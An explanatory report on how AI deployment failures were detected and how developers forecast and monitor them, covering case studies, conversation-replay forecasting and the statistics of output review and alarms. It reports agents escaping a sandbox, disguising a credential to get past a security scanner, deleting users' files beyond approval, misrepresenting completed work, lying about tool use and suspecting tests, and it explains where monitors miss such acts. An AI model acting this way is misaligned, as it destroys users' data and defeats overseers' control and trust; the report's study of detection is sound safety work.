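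Anthropic's staff also used Claude Code, but many had a different version from the public one. Even in the public version, an unrelated change hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took over a week. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

The instruction to write shorter answers had passed several weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company immediately removed the instruction. This fault was easy to measure, but the first tests were too narrow to detect it.

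Anthropic says users made it possible to find all three problems. InfoQ (2026) reports that one outside user, Stella Laurenzo, published an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Anthropic said more of its staff would use the exact public version and it would run broad tests on every change to the system prompt. It also planned to release risky changes more gradually.

### An agent that kept trying

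OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two failures by a model that can work by itself for very long periods. The company ran its existing pre-release tests before letting some of its staff use the model, but the tests didn't reveal the problems that followed.

In one task, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI told it to post the results only to the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's own instructions said to post them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. Its sandbox should have prevented this, but after about an hour the model found a weakness and posted the results. Earlier models had given up at this point. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

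In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so the model disguised a credential to get past the scanner. It explained what it was doing in both its reasoning and its comments to the user.

Repeated attempts can turn a very small chance of failure into a large one. Suppose each attempt to get around a restriction has an independent 0.1% chance of success. A model that stops after five attempts succeeds about 0.5% of the time, while one that makes 2,000 attempts succeeds about 86% of the time. A short test of the second model would miss most of this risk, even with the same task and sandbox.

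This was mainly a case of changed conditions, because OpenAI's tests suited models that worked for shorter periods. The safeguards also checked actions one at a time, so they could miss a series of actions that broke a rule even though each looked acceptable.

OpenAI found the problems during limited, monitored use by its own staff, although it hasn't said how long this took or how many people had access. It paused access, built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole series of actions and can pause the work.

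OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. Replaying known incidents is weak evidence about new kinds of failure, since OpenAI had just used incidents like these to improve the model and its safeguards. After restoring limited access, OpenAI reported several weeks without a serious case of the model getting around the safeguards.

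### Deleted files after a published warning

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model for coding, before release and reported in its system card that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted in coding tasks, though the rates were still low. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* recounts an example from the card. A user had approved deleting three named virtual machines (simulated computers). The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped what was running on them and deleted their workspaces.

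The card recommended that people supervise the model during longer coding jobs. Hyrax's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Deleting Production Data* (2026) dates the card to 26 June and the launch to 9 July. The AI Incident Database dates the first well-known case to 10 July, when Matt Shumer, the head of an AI company, stopped the model after it had deleted much of what was on his Mac. Other developers reported lost files, and one reported losing an entire production database.

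Tibot Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, said the company had investigated "a handful of reports" of GPT-5.6 Sol deleting files. According to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, he found that the deletions almost always happened when users had given the model full access to their computers, with no sandbox and no automatic review of risky actions. The model would try to set up a temporary folder and delete the user's home folder by mistake.

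We'd expect this pattern from lost correction, even if the model makes the mistake equally often in every mode. Suppose it tries to delete the wrong files in one of every 100,000 tasks, safeguards stop 99% of these attempts, and a tenth of tasks run in full-access mode, without safeguards. In a million tasks, it would make ten attempts on average. The one in full-access mode would succeed, and the other nine would cause an average of only 0.09 deletions, so about 92% of the deletions would happen in full-access mode.

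The overruled warning was a smaller cause. OpenAI knew about the risk and released the model with advice to supervise it, leaving customers responsible for much of the correction. Some had switched off the safeguards and weren't checking each step. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would change the model's instructions, steer users towards safer settings and add more safeguards.

We can't tell from the reports how often the deletions happened. Сизов (2026) points out in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* that a few users' accounts aren't statistically reliable evidence that the model alone caused the deletions, because many other things can go wrong on a developer's computer.

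In September, OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of a similar finding. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become less honest about its own actions and less likely to ask for permission before going ahead with a task. It also sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Without failure rates for both GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, we can't tell whether the new model was worse or OpenAI had become stricter.

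### Comparing causes and detection

| Case | Main cause | Who noticed | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Failure nobody measured | OpenAI, partly from user feedback | Within three days of release |
| Claude server faults | Changed conditions | Users | Early August, about three weeks before Anthropic investigated |
| Claude Code changes | Changed conditions and narrow tests | Users | Soon after the first change |
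| Long-running agent | Changed conditions | OpenAI, during monitored internal use | Not disclosed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol deletions | Lost correction | OpenAI, then users | Before release, then one day after launch |

Users helped detect every case except the one involving the long-running agent, which no customer could use. OpenAI was monitoring that agent, but its account doesn't make clear whether software or a person first noticed each problem. Automatic monitors are most useful for violations the developer can describe in advance, such as an agent leaving its sandbox, but nobody had written a rule that would catch Claude becoming forgetful.

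User complaints can reveal unexpected problems, but a fault that affects few users is hard to detect this way. Suppose a product has a million users and normally gets 10,000 complaints a week, give or take 500. If a fault affects 0.8% of users and 5% of those complain, it adds 400 complaints, which is within the usual variation. At the same complaint rate, a fault that affects 16% of users adds 8,000, which would be obvious. A fault that deletes files is easier to recognise, because one clear report is enough to start an investigation.

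None of these failures happened mainly because testers ran too few trials, even though the arithmetic of failure-free testing predicts many failures of that kind. They may be missing here because they rarely become public. If a model gives one person in a million a dangerous answer, that person may not recognise the danger, and a company that receives a single complaint may treat it as bad luck. A fault that affects many people in the same week is much more likely to lead to a published account.

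### The selection problem

People outside a company learn about a failure only if someone notices it and someone discloses it. Suppose obvious and subtle failures get past testing equally often, companies notice 80% of the obvious ones and 5% of the subtle ones, and they publish half of what they notice. Obvious failures would make up 94% of the published cases.

OpenAI's long-running agent may be an example. The blogger thezvi points out that the model revealed its escape from the sandbox by posting its results publicly. If it had also left the sandbox for other reasons, without posting anything, OpenAI might never have found out.

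Companies also don't publish everything they notice. In September 2026, outside researchers reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI then acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour.

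OpenAI published those rules less than two weeks later, together with six new incidents, including models inventing missing data and using an exposed access key. Constantin (2026) notes in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that all six involved unreleased research models or training runs. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, likewise covers only testing and the company's own use. Anthropic left out the names of the affected organisations and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

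Both sets of reports therefore come from settings where the developer can examine far more of its models' behavior than it can when customers use them. Companies may just be disclosing more of what they find, so a rise in published reports, like a rise in recorded failures, may not mean that models are failing more often.

Published cases also leave out the number of releases that went well, which we'd need to calculate how often checks fail. OpenAI said in its account of the sycophancy problem that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. The failure rate for these updates could be higher than one in five, because the others may have had serious faults that nobody noticed.

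## Forecasting failure rates by replaying real conversations

None of the tests that OpenAI required before releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update measured sycophancy, and users encountered it within days. A developer is more likely to find such unexpected failures early if it takes people's conversations with the old model and checks how the new one would have answered. OpenAI calls this *deployment simulation*. Williams and colleagues also use it to forecast how often each kind of failure will happen after release, and then check the forecasts against real use.

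### The five steps

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of failure that nobody is tracking yet.
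4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grader's instructions for each kind, and counts the responses that the grader flags. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. If the developer releases the model, it runs the same graders on real conversations and compares the two rates. It also checks whether any important kind of failure was missing from the list.

If the grader flags 20 of 100,000 simulated responses, the forecast failure rate is 0.02%, or 2,000 failures in 10 million responses. A random sample already contains each kind of request in roughly its real proportion, so the developer doesn't need to weight the results by an operational profile.

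The new model writes only one response per conversation, because the user's real next message may not fit that response. For example, if the old model gave a recipe, the user may have asked about the oven temperature, which makes no sense if the new model asked about allergies instead. A second model could play the user, but Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns.

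### What OpenAI tested

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly cover dishonest behaviour, such as inventing the results of a web search, though one counts how often the model writes that it is being tested. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading.

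The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered updated forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The team therefore couldn't have fitted the updated forecasts to those results, but OpenAI didn't have the updated forecasts when it decided to release the model.

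Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test set built from real conversations in which earlier models had failed. The other used the previous model's failure rates as its forecast for the new model.

### Predicting increases and decreases

The simulation was good at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common, as long as the change was large. Among harmful-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the challenging prompts. Across all 20 categories, including those the challenging prompts don't cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

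Part of the gap comes from extremist content. The challenging prompts never produced any with any model, so they predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong three times. Without extremism, the scores would be nine out of ten for the simulation and seven out of ten for the challenging prompts. For changes smaller than 1.5-fold, neither method did much better than guessing, with eight and nine right out of 14.

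A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change by 1.5 times, so it can't tell whether the 92% applies to a particular forecast. But it does know how large a change the simulation predicts. In the published figures for harmful content, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases and got the direction right in ten of them. One of the two mistakes was for violent wrongdoing in GPT-5.2, where the simulated rate fell by more than half but the real rate rose by about a quarter.

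### Predicting the rates themselves

Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. It says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others in every model. Any method that accounts for this will get a high correlation. Across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

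The preregistered test also found no advantage over reusing the old rates. These are some of the figures behind it, in flagged responses per 100,000:

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
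| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecasts were closer than GPT-5.2's rates in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only three of the other nine. The simulation did very well on lying about tools, which became three times as common, but badly on harassment, which hardly changed. GPT-5.2's rates came from real use, so they contained no simulation error, which makes them hard to improve on when little has changed.

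The result also depended on the scoring rule, which measured how improbable each forecast made the actual number of failures and so gave common failures the most weight. The forecast for extremism was too low by a factor of 3.5 but barely affected the score, because extremism is so rare. The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, and excluding this one category would put the simulation ahead. Excluding lying about tools instead would put it much further behind. With only 20 categories and a few of them dominating the score, the test had little power to detect a difference. Its p-value was 0.66, which is no evidence of an advantage.

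The simulation's forecasts scored better than those from challenging prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But Williams and colleagues corrected an error in the challenging-prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmatory. The original forecasts, made before the release, weren't significantly better than either alternative.

A developer could try applying the change predicted by the simulation to the old model's real rate. For harassment, the simulated rate fell by about 3%, from 37.6 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of about 54, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than the simulated 36.5 was. Among the nine harmful-content categories with published figures, this method would have improved four forecasts, left two about the same and made three worse. That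 is a small improvement, but nine categories from one release aren't enough to recommend the method.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this *calculator hacking*. It was a new failure that OpenAI's graders weren't looking for. Misleading users about where a sum came from does little harm, but a developer would want to know before release that its model misrepresents what it has done.

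Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and found calculator hacking. The replayed conversations came from GPT-5, which didn't show this behaviour, so replaying can reveal behaviour that is absent from the original conversations. This is encouraging, but it is only one retrospective success, and the failure was fairly common, with GPT-5.1's calculator hacking having the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

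For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. In 10 million responses, a developer relying on the forecast would have expected 170 cases and seen about 3,500. The forecast also implied a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled.

The same method can find a failure in one model and badly underestimate its rate in another. An audit needs only a few clear examples to discover a new kind of failure, but it can estimate the failure's rate accurately only if the simulation triggers it about as often as real use does. A habit that depends on a browser tool could easily be sensitive to how the simulated product handles that tool.

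The researchers also audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. They conclude that none occurred at a rate of about 1 in 35,000 or higher. At that rate, a failure would appear about 20 times on average, and almost certainly at least ten times. But the conclusion assumes that the audit detects every kind of failure that appears ten times or more, and calculator hacking is the only evidence for that. It also assumes that there are no more than ten new kinds of failure.

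### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because people's conversations have changed since the developer collected the sample. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by having the model replay both its own conversations and GPT-5.2's.

| Comparison | What it measures |
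|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replaying its own conversations, against its real rate | Error from the simulated environment |
| GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations, against replaying its own | Error from the sample of conversations |
| GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations, against its real rate | Full forecast error |

The first two ratios multiply to give the third. If the simulated environment halves the rate of some failure, and the old conversations contain twice as many requests that trigger it, the two errors cancel. The forecast is then exactly right by luck, so the next forecast may be wrong.

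The sample of conversations caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the simulated environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Most of the other large errors also came mainly from the simulated environment. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate responses differed from the software that serves ChatGPT's users, a problem they say they have since fixed.

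If they are right, the method can be improved, because developers have control over their software, though not over changes in what people ask. A developer can also measure the environment error before a release by simulating the current model on its own conversations. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 before releasing GPT-5.6, and the median error was again a factor of 1.5. Several errors were too large to be noise, so there was still room for improvement even with the same model and conversations on both sides.

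Using newer conversations may reduce the other error. Williams and colleagues drew their samples from a long stretch of past traffic, which can cover more seasons and events. They later found that, for a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under a single model than it did between successive models. Some of that variation came from changes OpenAI made to the system prompt, but the finding suggests that last month's traffic is a better guide than traffic from six months ago.

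### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying is much harder for an AI agent, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. Each call can depend on files, websites and services that have changed since the original conversation. The developer could connect the new model to the live systems, but the model might then delete real data during the test.

Williams and colleagues had another language model play the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. If the agent asks to run a program or read a web page, the simulator makes up a plausible result. To help it, the researchers gave it:

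- the original conversation, so that it could repeat real results when the new model made the same call
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services.

The original conversation also lets the simulator reproduce temporary faults, such as a service that failed to respond. Unexpected faults often lead agents to misbehave. One reply to Williams and colleagues' forum announcement adds that tool errors are among the things that prompt a model to reason about whether it is in a test.

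To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all the extra help, about the rate expected from guessing. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 replaying its own tasks had failure rates close to its real ones.

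GPT-5.4 couldn't spot the simulation, as its 49.5% result shows, but a better judge might. When OpenAI later used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge GPT-5.6 Sol's own runs, the judge picked the simulated ending 42% of the time. That is still fairly close to 50%, but both the judge and the model under test had changed, so we can't tell which made the difference. The original conversation is also least useful when the new model acts very differently from the old one, and a new kind of failure may well begin that way.

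### Use in later system cards

OpenAI has used the method for several releases since the study. Its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 includes a section on replayed coding tasks, where the model behaved worse than GPT-5.4 in most categories. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi notes that the worse behavior may come from the model taking more aggressive actions in general, but still counts it as backsliding.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the replays of ChatGPT conversations predicted about 30% fewer cases of misrepresenting completed work and 10% fewer of concealing uncertainty than for GPT-5.5. They contained no calculator hacking. After the GPT-5.4 forecast, that would be reassuring only if simulations of models known to do this now reproduce it at about its real rate. OpenAI used a lenient significance test for the predicted changes and didn't correct for multiple comparisons, so across ten categories it would get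 about one false positive even if nothing had changed.

OpenAI couldn't complete the fifth step for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison between forecasts and real rates infeasible. It promised to make such comparisons possible in future. A developer that keeps improving its method will often have this problem. It could keep the old version and run both for one release.

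OpenAI checked one forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol against real use. In replayed coding tasks, the model took more severity level 3 actions, which a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI then saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use. The check wasn't fully independent, because some of the replayed tasks came from staff who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol. But the forecast had warned of a real problem, and customers began reporting deleted files a day after the launch.

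OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a larger comparison, in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each replayed the same 54,218 coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) at severity 3 or higher. Astra's rate was 53% lower, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 69% if we treat the counts as independent, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

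But these figures count the monitor's flags, and the monitor relies heavily on the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI found is less likely to contain incriminating information in Astra's case. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious failures and only 37% of Astra's, the two models would have the same true rate of serious failures. A detection gap that large seems unlikely for the worst actions, because OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor can usually recognise highly destructive behaviour from the actions alone. It is a more serious worry for subtler failures, such as deliberately doing a poor job.

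Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model wrote about being tested, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. Suspicion is therefore less likely to explain the improvement, though Astra may have suspected a test without writing it down.

### Public conversations as a substitute

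Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 answer the last message in 100,000 of these chats, then compared the failure rates with those in real use.

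| | Recent ChatGPT conversations | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1.75 times | 2.44 times |
| Who can use them | OpenAI | Anyone |

That loss is surprisingly small for conversations two or three years out of date. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would fail more often in 63.9% of comparisons, versus 50% by chance. That isn't accurate enough to rely on for a single category.

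*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compares failure rates on WildChat, a public chat dataset, with rates in real use for five models. The correlation between the two was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a similar rate on WildChat and in real use, even though the chats long predate the model. An outside auditor could in principle have discovered the problem this way.

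Forecasts based on WildChat were much less accurate for failures connected with agents, such as promising to work in the background. In six such categories, the average error was about 37 times as large as in the others. A few very large errors probably account for most of that average, since nearly all the forecasts were within a factor of 11. Still, it makes sense that the forecasts were worse for these categories, because about two-thirds of the chats in the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

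Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, since it is hard to tell that a model is hiding its doubts without seeing them.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each answer was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits, the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). This could mean that ordinary chats can reveal the serious problems Petri looks for, or that both rankings mostly reflect how well each model handles common problems, such as making things up. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know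 which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

Outsiders cannot check how accurate WildChat forecasts are for models from companies other than OpenAI. The error figures come from OpenAI's traffic, and WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's older models, so its forecasts may be more accurate for OpenAI's models than for others.

### What a replay leaves out

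The ChatGPT forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, API traffic, Codex, and conversations with attached files. They also excluded Temporary Chats and users who had opted out of letting OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People might well choose those two options for their most sensitive questions. If the excluded traffic made up 40% of use and failed three times as often as the rest, the overall failure rate would be 1.8 times the forecast, even if the forecast were accurate for the traffic it covered.

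The sample also comes from people who were using the old model. If the new model can work alone for a day, some users will give it whole projects, and no old conversation will contain such a request. Each replayed conversation also includes the old model's earlier replies. If the new model tends to lead users astray slowly over 30 messages, a replay might never reveal the problem, because the new model writes only the last reply.

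The graders also limit the forecasts, because any blind spot they have affects both the simulated and the real rates. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 card that its grader for fabricated facts is known to raise more false alarms than the others. Fabricated facts was also the category that most lowered the simulation's score for GPT-5.4.

Replaying conversations still misses most rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed ones. A developer would need to replay 30 million for a 95% chance that it appears, and the audit would then have to detect a single example. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure just below that limit would happen nearly 5,000 times a day.

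Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause failures and then correcting for the bias, much as importance sampling does with responses. This could let developers forecast rarer failures if they can guess which conversations are risky. It wouldn't help with a failure that depends on a tool the old model never had.

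## Monitoring a system in use

Some failures will get past even a replay of real conversations, so the developer has to catch them after release. To do this, the developer needs a log of what the system did, a way to select outputs from it, a grader to judge them, a rule for when to raise an alarm, and someone with the authority to act.

People can review a system's past behaviour only if the software kept a record of it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during three cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some tests with internet access, including one from January that involved a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access,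 and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic couldn't have found the January incident if it had deleted its transcripts after three months.

The developer also has to decide whether to select single outputs, whole conversations or everything from one account. A monitor that checks one message at a time can miss a plan spread over many conversations. A September threat report from Anthropic (2026) therefore groups cases of misuse by the actor behind them.

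A monitor's alarm is of little use unless someone acts on it. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on an agent that had reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but OpenAI took another 2.5 hours to stop the run. A faster monitor would hardly have shortened the delay, because most of it came after detection.

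Developers can allow monitoring software to block an action before it runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that detects models trying to break out of a test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But its false alarms interrupt legitimate work, so they are more disruptive than those of a monitor that only adds cases to a queue.

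### How many outputs to review

Suppose people read m outputs chosen at random, and recognise a failure with probability q when they read one. Each output has a probability pq of being a failure that they recognise, so by the rule of three, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they need to read about

m = 3 / (pq)

If p is 1 in 100,000 and q is 0.6, they need to read 500,000 outputs. At a minute each, that would take one person more than 1,000 eight-hour days.

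| Failure rate | Outputs to read if q = 90% | If q = 60% | If q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,300 | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 330,000 | 500,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 33 million | 50 million | 300 million |

Seeing one failure shows that it can happen but gives little information about how often. Reviewers need to recognise roughly 100 failures to estimate the rate to within about 20% of its true value with 95% confidence. In the example with 500,000 outputs, they would need to read about 16 million outputs instead.

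The developer can roughly estimate q, the share of failures a reader catches, by having two people read the same outputs separately. Suppose one finds 60 failures and the other finds 50, with 30 in common. The first reader caught 30 of the other's 50, so that reader's q is about 60%, and there were probably about 100 failures in all. Together the readers found 80, so they both missed about 20. This works only if the two readers tend to miss different things. If confident, well-written errors fool them both, the true q is lower than this estimate.

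### When most alarms are false

Software can check every output, but when failures are rare, most of the outputs it flags will be acceptable. Suppose a system produces 10 million outputs a day and 1 in 10,000 is a failure. A classifier flags 95% of the failures (its *sensitivity*) and 1% of the acceptable outputs (its *false-positive rate*). It will flag 950 of the 1,000 failures, along with 99,990 acceptable outputs. Of about 101,000 flagged outputs, 0.94% are failures. Checking them all at a minute each would take about 210 people working eight-hour days.

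Making the classifier more sensitive would barely help, because even if it caught every failure, 99% of its flags would still be false. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise the share of correct flags to 8.7%.

A second grader can do much of this work. It reads only the flagged outputs, so the developer can afford a slower and better model. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real failures it sees and 2% of the false alarms:

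| | Outputs | Real failures | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 100,940 | 950 | 0.94% |
| Confirmed by the second grader | 2,855 | 855 | 30% |

Six people could read the remaining 2,855 outputs, but the whole system would miss another 95 failures, lowering its sensitivity to 85.5%.

The 2% figure is optimistic, because the second grader may flag the same harmless things as the first, such as a security engineer's routine questions about malware. If it confirmed half of the false alarms, people would have to read about 51,000 outputs, and fewer than 2% of those would contain real problems. The developer therefore has to measure the second grader on outputs that the first one flagged, since its accuracy on ordinary outputs could be much higher.

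### Working back to the true failure rate

The share of outputs that a classifier flags is not the failure rate, but the developer can convert one to the other. If the classifier has sensitivity s and false-positive rate e, it flags a share f = ps + (1 − p)e of all outputs. Solving for p gives

p = (f − e) / (s − e)

In the example, f is 1.0094%, e is 1% and s is 95%, so p is 0.0094% ÷ 0.94, or 0.01%, which is correct.

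The formula works well for common failures but is close to useless for rare ones. Suppose the developer believes that the false-positive rate is 1.01% when it is actually 1%. The estimated failure rate would be slightly below zero, so an error of 0.01 percentage points would hide all 1,000 failures. An equal error in the other direction would double the estimate. To measure the false-positive rate to within 0.01 points, the developer would need about 3.8 million outputs known to be acceptable.

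Checking a random sample of the flags makes more sense. If people read 5,000 of the 100,940 and find 47 real failures, the day's flags contain about 950, give or take 270. Dividing by the sensitivity gives about 1,000 failures in all. This calculation doesn't use the false-positive rate, though it still depends on the sensitivity.

Sensitivity is hard to measure on real traffic. The 50 failures that the classifier missed are among 9.9 million outputs that it didn't flag, and reviewers would have to read about 600,000 of those outputs for a 95% chance of including even one failure. Developers therefore mostly measure sensitivity on planted or invented failures, and a classifier may do much worse on kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant.

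### Deciding what people read

Suppose reviewers can read 10,000 outputs a day. A random sample of that size from the 10 million would contain about one failure, while a sample of 9,000 of the flagged outputs and 1,000 of the others would contain about 85.

They can still estimate the total number of failures, as with the weighted test results earlier, by counting each failure they find as 1 divided by its output's chance of being selected. A flagged output has about a 9% chance, so each failure among them counts as about 11. An unflagged output has a chance of about 1 in 9,900, so a single failure found there would add about 9,900 to the estimate, and the total could change sharply from one day to the next.

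The 1,000 unflagged outputs will usually contain no failures. By the rule of three, a clean sample of that size is consistent with nearly 30,000 failures a day among the outputs the classifier did not flag. After a month of clean samples, this upper bound falls to about 1,000 a day, if the failure rate stays the same and the reviewers recognise failures when they read them.

Spending a tenth of the reviewers' time on outputs that look fine is worthwhile because the classifier is set up to flag only failures that someone has described to it. A common but unforeseen failure would appear in those 1,000 outputs. If 2% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o update had been badly sycophantic, a random 1,000 would have contained about 20 of them on the first day, although reviewers might not have recognised them as a problem.

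### Noticing a change

Failure counts go up and down by chance, so the developer needs a rule for when a rise is real. Waiting for one terrible day is slow. *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, instead adds up the excess from day to day:

new total = old total + today's failures − k

If the total would fall below zero, it goes back to zero. The alarm sounds when the total passes a limit h. The developer sets the allowance k between the normal daily count and the count they want to detect.

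Suppose reviewers read the same number of outputs each day and normally confirm about 10 failures. The developer wants to know if the daily count rises to 15, and chooses k = 12 and h = 15.

| Day | Failures confirmed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 | 17 | 14 |
| 6 | 18 | 20 (alarm) |

With these settings, there would be a false alarm roughly once every two or three years, and a real rise to 15 a day would take about six days to detect on average. A simpler rule, which sounds the alarm when one day's count is above 20, would give a false alarm about every 20 months and take about 12 days to detect the same rise.

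If those ten confirmed failures represent 1,000 actual ones, a 50% rise still means about 3,000 extra failures in the six days before the alarm. When a failure is as serious as an agent deleting a database, the developer should investigate the first case instead of waiting for a trend.

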